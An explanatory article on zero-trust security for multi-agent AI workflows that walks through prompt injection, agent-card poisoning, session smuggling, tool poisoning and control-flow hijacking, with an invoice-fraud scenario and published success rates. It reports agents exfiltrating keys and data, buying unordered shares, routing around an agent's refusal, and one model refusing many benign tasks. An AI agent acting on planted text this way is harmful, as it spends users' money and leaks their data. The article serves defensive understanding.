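# Attacks on cooperating AI agents and what they mean for zero-trust security

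## What is zero trust, and what is a multi-agent workflow?

Zero trust is a security design that checks every request and never grants access because of where a user, device or program is located. Organisations adopted it during the 2010s to protect the files, databases and applications their employees use. Many now also give work to AI agents, which are language models that take actions through other software. They often link several agents into a multi-agent workflow, in which one agent reads incoming material, another plans and another acts. An attacker who plants text where one agent will read it may be able to steer what the others do, even though every agent keeps its valid identity and stays within its permissions.

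### From the perimeter to the single request

Before zero trust, most organisations defended a perimeter. A firewall separated the office network from the internet, and remote staff connected through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that in effect placed their computers on the office network. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare this arrangement to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can move freely inside.

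That works well enough while everybody is in company buildings, but less well once staff take laptops and phones home and the company rents its servers from a cloud provider, because much of what needs protection is then outside the wall. A break-in also spreads easily. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts unauthorised movement from one internal system to the next, known as lateral movement, among the biggest challenges for federal agencies.

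The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, was already arguing against trust based on network location in 2004, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Google became the best-known early case. Attackers broke into its systems in 2010, and SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that this attack led the company to move away from basing access on private networks. Its replacement, BeyondCorp, eliminated the privileged office network. Employees reach the company's applications by the same route whether they are in a Google building or a coffee shop, and they face the same checks on the person and the device.

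Checks of that kind depend on good records. Google keeps an inventory of every device it manages, and each device carries a certificate, a cryptographic credential that points to its entry in the inventory. A second database, tied to the personnel systems, updates whenever someone joins, changes roles or leaves. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up under the same title, describes how a program sorts devices into tiers of trust, using evidence such as disk encryption and recent security updates. A laptop that lacks a critical update may reach only the services that repair it, and the company can block a stolen one from every service.

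The rules can be narrow. Ward and Beyer give the example of a finance application open only to the finance operations group, on managed devices that are not engineering machines. The requirements for viewing a record can also be looser than those for changing it.

Rose and colleagues turned this sort of practice into a general description. In their definition, zero trust aims at accurate decisions on each request, on the working assumption that attackers are already in the network, and it grants least privilege, meaning only the access that the task needs. They set out seven tenets:

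1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from the office network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access comes one session at a time and with least privilege, and access to one resource does not open another.
4. A changeable policy decides on access. It takes in the identity of the user or program, the state of the device and, where useful, past behaviour or circumstances such as the time of day.
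5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and software, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Proof of identity and permission comes before access, and the organisation may ask for both again while access lasts.
7. The organisation gathers as much information as it can about its devices, its network and the requests it receives, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that few organisations will meet in full. They are also somewhat loose about how often access must be checked. The definition describes a decision per request, while the third tenet grants access per session and allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person reading a few files, but larger for an agent, which can do a great deal in one session.

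### One request, step by step

The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the request, carries out the decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection. Some products combine the engine and administrator.

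Ward and Beyer describe an engineer opening Google's internal code review tool. The request goes first to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of the application, and the laptop presents its certificate. In NIST's terms, the proxy is the policy enforcement point. It has not yet identified the engineer, so it redirects them to a sign-on page. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity, receives a short-lived token, and returns to the proxy, which now has evidence about both the engineer and the laptop.

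The Access Control Engine, the counterpart of NIST's policy decision point, then decides whether to allow the request. It checks that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, and that the device is managed, in good standing and sufficiently trusted. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the application; otherwise, it refuses the request. The engine repeats the checks on each later request, so a laptop that loses its good standing loses access almost immediately. Osborn and colleagues report that a change typically reached the enforcement points in less than a second.

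An enforcement point cannot control what happens behind it. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix with staff and crew near the gates, and everyone there is considered trusted. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone. Enforcement points should therefore be as close to each resource as possible, so that the zone behind each one is small.

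### Agents, tools and the protocols that connect them

A language model on its own only produces text. It can list the steps for chasing a late delivery, but the user has to carry them out and so becomes the model's hands (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent is a language model that chooses actions and takes them itself, using tools, to complete a task. A tool is a function that another program offers, such as searching a mailbox or making a bank transfer.

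The model uses tools only through an ordinary program around it, called the host. The host sends the model a text containing the model's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model returns either an answer or the name of a tool and its input values. If the model names a tool, the host makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the model to choose the next step. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the host stops it.

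Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common format for connecting models to tools. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called servers, and the host opens a separate connection to each. The host has most of the security duties. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the context that server needs, and enforces the user's consent. The model chooses which tool to call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but does not require this.

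MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month as of July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the version released that month, each request now carries its own context and includes the tool's name in its header, where a gateway can read it and refuse the call. This makes the gateway a natural policy enforcement point for zero trust. However, the gateway checks one call at a time, and users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. According to a post on tool descriptions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the risk comes more from that combination than from any single server.

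A multi-agent workflow is a task that several agents carry out by passing data, reports and requests to one another. One agent is usually the orchestrator, which divides the task, calls the other agents and decides what happens next. The others are specialists, each with its own instructions and a short list of tools. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, give the usual reasons for working this way: a single model copes less well with long tasks that need planning and specialist knowledge, and if it fails, the whole system fails. Splitting the work can also improve security, because each specialist can be limited to the permissions its part requires.

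Agents can exchange information by messaging each other directly or by using shared memory. Shared memory is a store, such as a file or a database, where one agent leaves notes for others to read. Another agent may read those notes much later, while working on a different task.

For direct exchanges between agents that different teams or companies have built, there is a second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025, and Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) puts its backing at more than 150 organisations, with live use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects:

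- An agent card is a file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or waiting for input.
- A message carries text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

To delegate work, an agent fetches another agent's card, sends that agent a message, follows the task through its states and collects the artifact. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, a card can carry a cryptographic signature as evidence of identity. By design, the caller still does not see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Very often, that agent uses MCP tools or other people's data to produce the result.

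A typical workflow has five layers: the user who sets the goal, the orchestrator, the specialist agents, their tools, and the data those tools access. Requests pass down through these layers, and text passes back up.

### Paying the invoices

Suppose a company uses a multi-agent system to pay its suppliers. An accounts employee who is authorized to approve payments asks the system to pay this week's invoices. Four agents share the job, with the following permissions.

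| Agent | May read | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The invoices mailbox and its attachments | Report each invoice's supplier, amount, due date and bank account to the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the other agents' reports | Call the other three agents, decide the order of work, report to the user |
| Records agent | The supplier register: names, bank accounts and open orders | Answer the orchestrator's questions, without changing the register |
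| Payments agent | The orchestrator's payment requests and the company's account balance | Pay up to €10,000 at a time to the account named in the request |

All four can also read and add to a file of notes about the job, which serves as their shared memory. Anyone can email the invoices mailbox.

On an ordinary day, a cleaning firm emails a bill for €4,200. The intake agent reads it and reports the details. The orchestrator has the records agent check whether the firm is a known supplier and whether the account number matches the register. Both are in order, so the orchestrator instructs the payments agent to pay. Policy enforcement points in front of the mailbox, the register and the bank connection check which agent is making each call and whether it has permission.

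The work is divided so that no agent both reads strangers' email and spends money. However, the amount and account number in the payment request still come from the text of a stranger's email. The permissions also don't require the orchestrator to consult the records agent before it pays. It does so because its instructions describe the job that way and because the reports it receives give it no reason to do otherwise.

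### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. In the invoice case, it could be a sentence deep in an attachment instructing whatever software reads the file to report a different bank account.

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-written program sends a database its command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the database stores the name without running it, whatever the name contains. A language model receives both instructions and data through a single channel. The host joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. Hosts mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give the user's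 words more weight than words from a web page or an email. This training makes a model less likely to follow the wrong text, but no rule in the computation prevents a sentence in an attachment from having the effect it would have had in the user's own request.

Developers cannot solve this problem by training a model to ignore everything it reads, since an agent is useful only if what it reads affects what it does. An honest invoice consists largely of instructions to pay a certain sum to a certain account by a certain date. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also relies on models responding to what they read. It recommends passing the error message from a failed tool call to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. The model has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow, and the attacker's text is part of what it uses to decide.

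Fixed formats help somewhat. An MCP tool can declare in advance that its result will contain, for example, a number and a short text, and the host can reject any result that doesn't match. An attacker can't put a sentence in a field that accepts only a number, but can put one in a free-text field, and invoices, emails and agents' reports are mostly free text. In a multi-agent workflow, one agent's report becomes the next agent's input, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, one model's corrupted output can reach the others as malicious input.

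Engineers developed zero trust for people at managed computers and for programs whose code fixes what they do, and several of its assumptions hold less well for agents. One is that whoever asks for access is a person working at human speed. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) lists this among the premises of BeyondCorp that no longer suffice. Another is that a program with a known identity will behave as it did when the organisation approved it, whatever documents it has read since. Access rules also tend to rest on the assumptions that a user wants every request made under their authority, and that whoever holds a permission will use it for its intended purpose. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Rose and colleagues partly anticipated the problem in 2020, when they wrote that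 an attacker might trick an automated program into doing a task on the attacker's behalf, although they had in mind programs that help administer a network's security.

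## Can an attacker pose as an agent or alter its messages?

Some attacks target the connections between agents rather than the agents themselves. In the invoice system, an attacker posing as the records agent could confirm a false bank account to the orchestrator. An attacker able to alter messages could change the account number in the payment request after the orchestrator had finished its checks. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already on the network and may try either attack. The cryptographic defences are mature, but they give less protection when the attacker runs an agent or tool with its own valid identity.

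### False entries in agent discovery

Under A2A, an orchestrator finds an agent outside its own system by fetching the agent's card from a standard address on the provider's website. The name, description and skills on the card are free text, and the host adds them to the orchestrator's context so the model can decide whether to use the agent. Whoever writes the card can therefore influence the orchestrator before the remote agent receives any request (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026).

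The attacker can register a domain and publish a card there, which costs little and requires no break-in. The attacker can also take over a legitimate provider's website and replace its card. Ghumare describes a variant called shadowing, in which the false card copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which requests are sent. If the accounts department used an outside service to check suppliers, a shadowed card would send the orchestrator's questions to the attacker, who could answer that every account number was correct.

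A card can also carry hidden instructions. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates this with a hotel booking. The host agent had already collected cards from remote agents, and the description on one contained an instruction from the attacker. When a user asked for a room and gave a name, travel dates and payment card details, the host combined the request, the stored agent cards and the list of tools into one prompt for the model. The model first sent the whole booking to the attacker's address and then delegated the task to the hotel agent as usual. Both steps used tools the host agent was allowed to use. Keysight, which sells software that simulates such attacks, gives no success rate.

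Signed cards are the main defence against substitution. The publisher puts the card in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same characters, and signs it with a private key that only the publisher holds. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, the signature travels with the card and so remains valid after the card is stored or passed through a registry.

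This works only if the client already knows which key to expect. A signature can include the address of the public key, and an attacker who has taken over the website at that address can supply a false card and a key that validates it. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) recommends that a registry vouch for its entries, but A2A has no standard registry. Signing is also optional in A2A, and a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or hidden instructions.

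To catch those, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a filter that checks a card's format, looks for suspicious wording and then asks a language model to judge the content. When they planted attacks in real cards, the filter with the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, it caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, depending on which of nine models it used. The model also reads the attacker's text, and some attacks target the model itself. For now, few organisations need to rely on such a filter for cards from strangers, because public cards are rare. The same researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310. A company that works with a few known partners can keep its own list of approved agents and their keys.

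### Interception of messages

Once two agents are in contact, an attacker may try to intercept their messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker could achieve by controlling only the messages that reach one agent. The attacker had no access to the other agents, the tools or the databases, and knew only the task, not how the system was arranged or which models it used. The researchers assumed the attacker could intercept messages and did not test this on a network. They consider interception most plausible where agents run on different servers.

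The attacker in these experiments was a language model. It read each message meant for the victim agent, judged how well its previous instruction had worked, and sent the victim a new instruction suited to the conversation. The victim's replies then went to the other agents as normal. The tasks were multiple-choice science questions and short programming problems. In some runs the attacker's goal was a specific result, such as a changed answer or an extra function that scans the names of files on the user's computer, and in others it was to make the system refuse to help.

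The researchers tested four arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, pairs of agents discuss the task and report to an agent above them. In a complete network, every agent can message every other agent, and in a random network, the connections vary from task to task. The attack success rates below are for systems built with AutoGen, a common framework for multi-agent workflows.

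| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answers to biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Add the file-scanning function to programs | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Make the system refuse biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

Discussion helped when the change was easy to notice. An agent that had worked out the right answer could object to a wrong one, but an extra function did not interfere with the program, so the other agents had little reason to object. Even for the biology questions, the protection depended on whose messages the attacker controlled. In the complete network, the attack succeeded 43.9% of the time when it targeted the second agent to speak and 95.3% of the time when it targeted the third and last.

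He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems whose agents play the roles of staff at a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded against the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of attempts against the two agents involved in writing code. The researchers attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix each phase's goal and expected output and so leave less room for a stray instruction. All of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models. But an attacker with this access to the invoice system could change an account number on its way to the payments agent without having to persuade a model of anything.

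Mutual TLS prevents that. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects ordinary web pages. The server presents a certificate, in which an authority the client trusts links the server's name to a public key. The server signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on temporary secret keys, which they use to encrypt their messages and detect any change on the way. On the web, usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client does too, so each side knows the other's identity before any A2A message passes between them, as certified's *Integrate with A2A* explains. An attacker on the network who has neither private key cannot read the messages, alter them unnoticed or pose as either side.

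The protection covers one connection at a time. If messages pass through a gateway or a queue that decrypts them, whoever controls that component can read and change them. The protection also doesn't cover notes in shared memory, which anyone with write access to the file can edit. If agents sign each message, the recipient can detect a change made anywhere along the route, but a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker injected text into the sender's own input. Many systems don't check messages at all. He, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most existing frameworks let agents act on whatever messages they receive.

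### Stolen credentials and short-lived identities

An attacker who cannot break the connection may instead steal the credential that opens it. Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a fixed secret that may stay valid for months and works for anyone who has a copy. A short-lived workload identity instead gives a running program, or workload, a certificate that expires within minutes or hours. An issuing service checks which program it is and where it is running before giving it the certificate, which the program then renews automatically. Someone who copies the certificate and its private key can pose as the agent only until the certificate expires.

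An attacker who controls the running program keeps access for longer, because the program receives a new certificate as each old one expires. If the four invoice agents run inside one program with one certificate, an enforcement point cannot distinguish the payments agent from the intake agent, which reads email from strangers. To limit each agent to its own permissions, the company has to give each one a separate identity and keep the private keys apart.

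Certificates and signed cards both rely on public-key cryptography. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the effect on agents' credentials is unclear. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

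### A malicious agent in an open session

A certificate identifies the agent at the other end of a connection, but whoever runs that agent may still be hostile. In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it named agent session smuggling. An A2A session can run over many turns because a remote agent may need more details to finish a task. A malicious agent can use those turns to send instructions between the client's request and the final answer.

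Unit 42 built a financial assistant with access to a user's investment portfolio and a tool for buying shares. The financial assistant delegated questions about market news to a research assistant, which the team made malicious. In this scenario, the attacker only needs the victim agent to connect to an agent the attacker controls. The attacker does not need stolen credentials or a position on the victim's network.

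In the first of two demonstrations, the research assistant answered a request for news with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's replies gradually disclosed its instructions, the details of its tools and its whole conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant sent extra requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. Unit 42 assumed here that the attacker already knew what tools were available, which the first attack could have revealed. The user still received a news summary. The developer's screen showed the exchanges between the assistants, but a finished product would normally show only the final answer. Unit 42 gives no success rates and had not seen the attack in use.

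Mutual TLS would not have helped, because it would have delivered the smuggled instructions intact. Signed cards keep out impostors, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they do not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. It mainly recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. That could have stopped the share purchase but probably not the disclosure, since few systems would ask a person to approve each answer to another agent's question.

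Unit 42 also suggests recording the purpose of the original request and ending the session if later messages drift from it. If the user asked for news, an order to buy shares would be easier to detect than a question about what the user already owns, which is closer to the original request and could easily pass a filter. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as in the invoice system, but it would rise if the company added an outside agent to the workflow.

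Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in A2A itself, because the technique exploits the trust between agents and would affect any protocol that keeps track of a conversation over several turns. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the standard in *A2ABreak*. They used language models, with human checks, to turn the A2A specification into a map of 37 states and the permitted steps between them. They then searched the map for sequences that break one of the specification's own security goals. They assumed an attacker who is fully authenticated, follows every rule and faces every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Experts reviewed the results by hand and upheld 73% of them, leaving eleven weaknesses.

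One problem is that the A2A specification does not tie a context, the identifier that groups related tasks into a conversation, to the client that started it. Another authenticated client can therefore add tasks to the context, see its contents and influence later exchanges. A second problem is that agents describe their own skills and nobody has to verify them. A rogue agent can advertise work it cannot do, collect the confidential data that comes with the task and return an invented result. A third problem arises when one agent passes work to another. Each connection identifies only the two parties it joins, and the user's identity is not passed on, so an agent in the middle can collect credentials meant for others. Delegated tokens address this problem. Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity problems to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

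### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Tools create a similar opening, because the model reads each tool's description before deciding what to call. *MCP Security Notification* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) showed that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions, an attack Invariant Labs named tool poisoning. The attack requires that the user connect to a server the attacker controls, or that the attacker gain control of a server the user has already connected. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, tested the attack on Cursor, a popular coding assistant.

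The first test used a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description instructed the model to read private files and pass their contents to the tool in an extra input field. Cursor's agent did so, sending the server a settings file that can hold credentials for other MCP servers and a private key for logging in to other computers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key being sent.

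In the second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false rules about how to use the email tool. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The adding tool did not have to run. A gateway in front of the email server would have received a permitted call from an authorised agent, but with the wrong address.

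The notification gives no success rates, but later tests suggest that attacks through MCP servers were often effective. *MCPSecBench* (2025) reports success rates above 75% on the Claude, OpenAI and Cursor platforms for attacks on the server side of MCP, which is a broader category. *MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests on real MCP servers, found that text written for ordinary prompt injection became much less effective when moved into a tool description, so a low success rate with reused text is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

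Pinning detects changes to a tool after approval. When a user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its definition, a short value computed from the full text. Before later use, the host recomputes the hash and refuses the tool if it has changed. This stops what Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, in which a server presents a harmless description for approval and replaces it afterwards. Pinning does not help if the description was malicious from the start, so someone has to read the full text before approving it, including the parts that the normal screen leaves out.

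Keeping unfamiliar servers out of sessions that use sensitive tools would have prevented the email attack, as would a check in the email server itself. The hardened test servers in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) use lists of permitted values and check sensitive inputs in their own code. An email server built this way could refuse an unlisted recipient whatever the model had read. Pinning also leaves the server's code and results unchecked. A server can keep its approved description and start returning malicious text, and the host cannot pin the results because a useful tool returns different ones from call to call.

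## How can one document hijack agents that are all honest?

Control-flow hijacking requires only a document, whereas an attacker who publishes a false agent card, intercepts messages or runs a malicious tool must first control something the system connects to. The attacker writes a web page, a file or an email attachment and waits for an honest agent to read it. That agent's report then leads the orchestrator to call agents the task does not need, or to give the wrong work to those it does. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) first demonstrated the attack, using systems in which every agent worked for the user. In the worst cases, the system ran the attacker's code on the user's computer or sent private data out of the agents' isolated environment.

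### Reports that decide what happens next

An orchestrator seldom opens files and web pages itself, so it works from what the specialists report. Triedman and colleagues divide the content of those reports into data, which is the material the user wants the system to work on, and metadata, which is information about the work, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. When the intake agent reports that an invoice is for €4,200, the orchestrator copies that data into a payment request. When the agent reports that an attachment will not open until another program has converted it, the orchestrator uses that metadata to decide which agent to call next.

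When a conventional program cannot open a file, the operating system returns an error code, and nothing written in the file can produce that code. An agent writes both data and metadata, such as error reports, as sentences in the same message, and bases both on what it has read. A document that looks like an error message can therefore lead the agent to report an error that never occurred.

Triedman and colleagues model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, in which each point is an agent and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can pass work or information to the second. In the invoice system, arrows run both ways between the orchestrator and each specialist, and no arrow joins the intake agent to the payments agent. As the agents carry out a task, they produce an action trace, the ordered list of their actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. If an agent reads the attacker's document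 at step k, the actions up to aₖ have already happened, but the attack replaces the rest with actions that serve the attacker.

Limiting each agent to approved contacts does not stop the attack if a chain of those contacts leads from the agent that reads the document to an agent that can do harm. For example, the intake agent cannot contact the payments agent directly, but it reports to the orchestrator, which can. Systems with an orchestrator almost always have such a chain, because the orchestrator's job is to connect the specialists.

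### From a stranger's email to a payment

Suppose an attacker emails the invoices mailbox a bill that names a real supplier but gives the attacker's own account number. The records agent would find that the number does not match the register, so the attacker needs the orchestrator to skip that check. The attack could go as follows:

1. The attachment contains text that resembles an automatic notice from the company's own systems. According to the notice, the supplier register is offline and the accounts department has already confirmed the supplier's new account.
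2. The intake agent reads the attachment and mentions the notice in its report, because an outage would affect the job.
3. The orchestrator receives the report, which no longer shows that the notice came from a stranger's email.
4. The orchestrator changes its plan, skips the records agent and asks the payments agent to pay.
5. The payments agent receives a properly formed request from the orchestrator, for a sum within its limit, and makes the payment.

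Triedman and colleagues call this laundering because the attacker's text reaches the orchestrator as the finding of a trusted specialist, though the attacker has not taken over any agent or stolen any credential. The damage depends on what the other specialists can do. The invoice agents can lose money, but many systems also include a specialist that writes and runs code. A false report can then describe a fault and list a certain program as the fix. If the specialist runs the program, the attacker gains access to whatever that specialist's computer can reach.

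### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so it had permission to write files in its home directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

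Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", Tymshare and the user, with no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file.

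Hardy rejects having the compiler check the file names it receives, because the directory held other sensitive files, new ones might appear later, and some users might have good reason to send output there. Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and use another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

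A hijacked orchestrator is a confused deputy too. It acts with the user's authority, but whoever wrote the document has influenced how it uses that authority. The problem is harder to fix than it was in the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of their code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system. An orchestrator has no line of code that separates decisions based on the user's request from decisions based on the attacker's text.

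### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested systems built with three frameworks, using three orchestrators from AutoGen and one each from Crew AI and MetaGPT. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attacks came in local files and web pages.

Averaged across the models, malicious web pages led to code execution in 67% to 77% of runs with the AutoGen orchestrators, 53% with Crew AI and 49% with MetaGPT. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. The averages given here are calculated from the paper's results for each model. The paper prints averages of 45% to 64%, but two of its AutoGen tables appear to swap the averages for web pages and local files.

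Earlier prompt injection attacks, which put an instruction to the model directly into the text, scored near zero on the same systems. This suggests that models that ignored a plain instruction from a stranger would act on a similar request when it looked like part of the work. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the earlier attacks used old templates that the models' developers could already have trained against.

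Some agents recognised the attacker's text as unsafe and refused to act on it, yet the system ran the code anyway. One agent's refusal does not stop the others from acting. An agent that declines to run a program may still describe it in its report, and the orchestrator can treat the refusal as an obstacle to finishing the task and look for another route. That route may lead to an agent that runs any code the orchestrator requests. This second agent may never see the web page or learn of the refusal. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, because each may behave safely when it receives the malicious text directly.

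### Tests on newer systems

All four models in those experiments date from 2024, and developers have since trained their models much more heavily against prompt injection. But the attack does not depend on a particular framework. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) reproduces it in Google's Agent Development Kit. In the basic demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the agent that reads the page passes code from the page to another agent, which runs the code.

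Trail of Bits, a security company, also showed that the harmful action can come long after an agent reads the malicious page. One page planted a false user preference in an agent's memory, telling it to send any code it found straight to the agent that runs code. When the user later asked about a page on birds that contained some code, the system ran the code. In another demonstration, a language model checked web content for attacks, but the attacker had put the instruction in the page's address, which the check did not cover. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

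An attacker can also use hijacking to reach data that access controls protect. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator directed two agents, one that queried a staff database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when the person using the system had the right to see it. The attacker lacked that right but could write text in the public table's department name field.

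The attack began when an authorised employee asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the attacker's text along with the answer, fetched the social security numbers and returned them with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passed this request to the email agent. Neither specialist knew that the other existed, but the attacker did not need them to, because the orchestrator could call both.

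Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the wording of the attack, the employee's question and the size of the database. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the numbers under at least one version of the attack. The attacks could succeed even when the attacker did not know the database's layout.

None of this shows that several agents are easier to hijack than one. Malla and Siby (2026) tested that directly in *From Monoliths to Swarms* by giving the same tasks and tools either to a single agent or to a team. In one test, the user asked the system to buy a product and, if anything went wrong, to look for known fixes online and apply them. The shop's checkout always returned an error. In a forum post, the attacker claimed to fix the error by saving the details of the current session to a file and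 uploading it to a site that would supposedly check them. Anyone with those details could act as the logged-in user.

In the team, a shopping agent ran into the error, a research agent found the post, and a file agent saved and uploaded the details. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker received the details, and each figure is based on 36 runs.

| Model | Single agent | Team of agents |
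|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Malla and Siby attribute the team's weakness partly to lost context. By the time the file agent was asked to upload the file, it no longer had the information that the file contained session details, and the request came from another agent on the team. GPT-5.2 is an exception, but when teams running on GPT models failed to complete the attack, it was usually because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. The user's request also made the attack easier by authorising the agents to apply fixes from strangers. However, the single agent and the team received the same request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost most of its resistance when the work was divided.

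Malla and Siby devised another attack that works only on a team. A website asks the visiting agent for its role and tells it to bring in a second agent. A second website then tells the second agent to hand a task back to the first agent, which is still waiting for the second to finish. The two block each other and the run crashes. With ordinary instructions, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% on GPT-5.2 and 58% on GPT-5.4. It never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user. However, with ordinary instructions, Sonnet 4.6 still gave its role to the first website every time. The crash comes from how Crew AI handles handovers, so another framework might fail differently or recover.

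The strongest models of 2026 resist ready-made attacks much better than earlier models did. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted a standard set of prompt injection tests to systems with an orchestrator and two to four specialists. The tasks were office work, banking, workplace chat and travel, and each model faced 949 attempts. When the systems had no special defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5.

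Those low figures probably overstate how safe the newest models are. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a system and try again. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, so part of its resistance may come from attempting fewer tasks.

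### Secure agents in an insecure system

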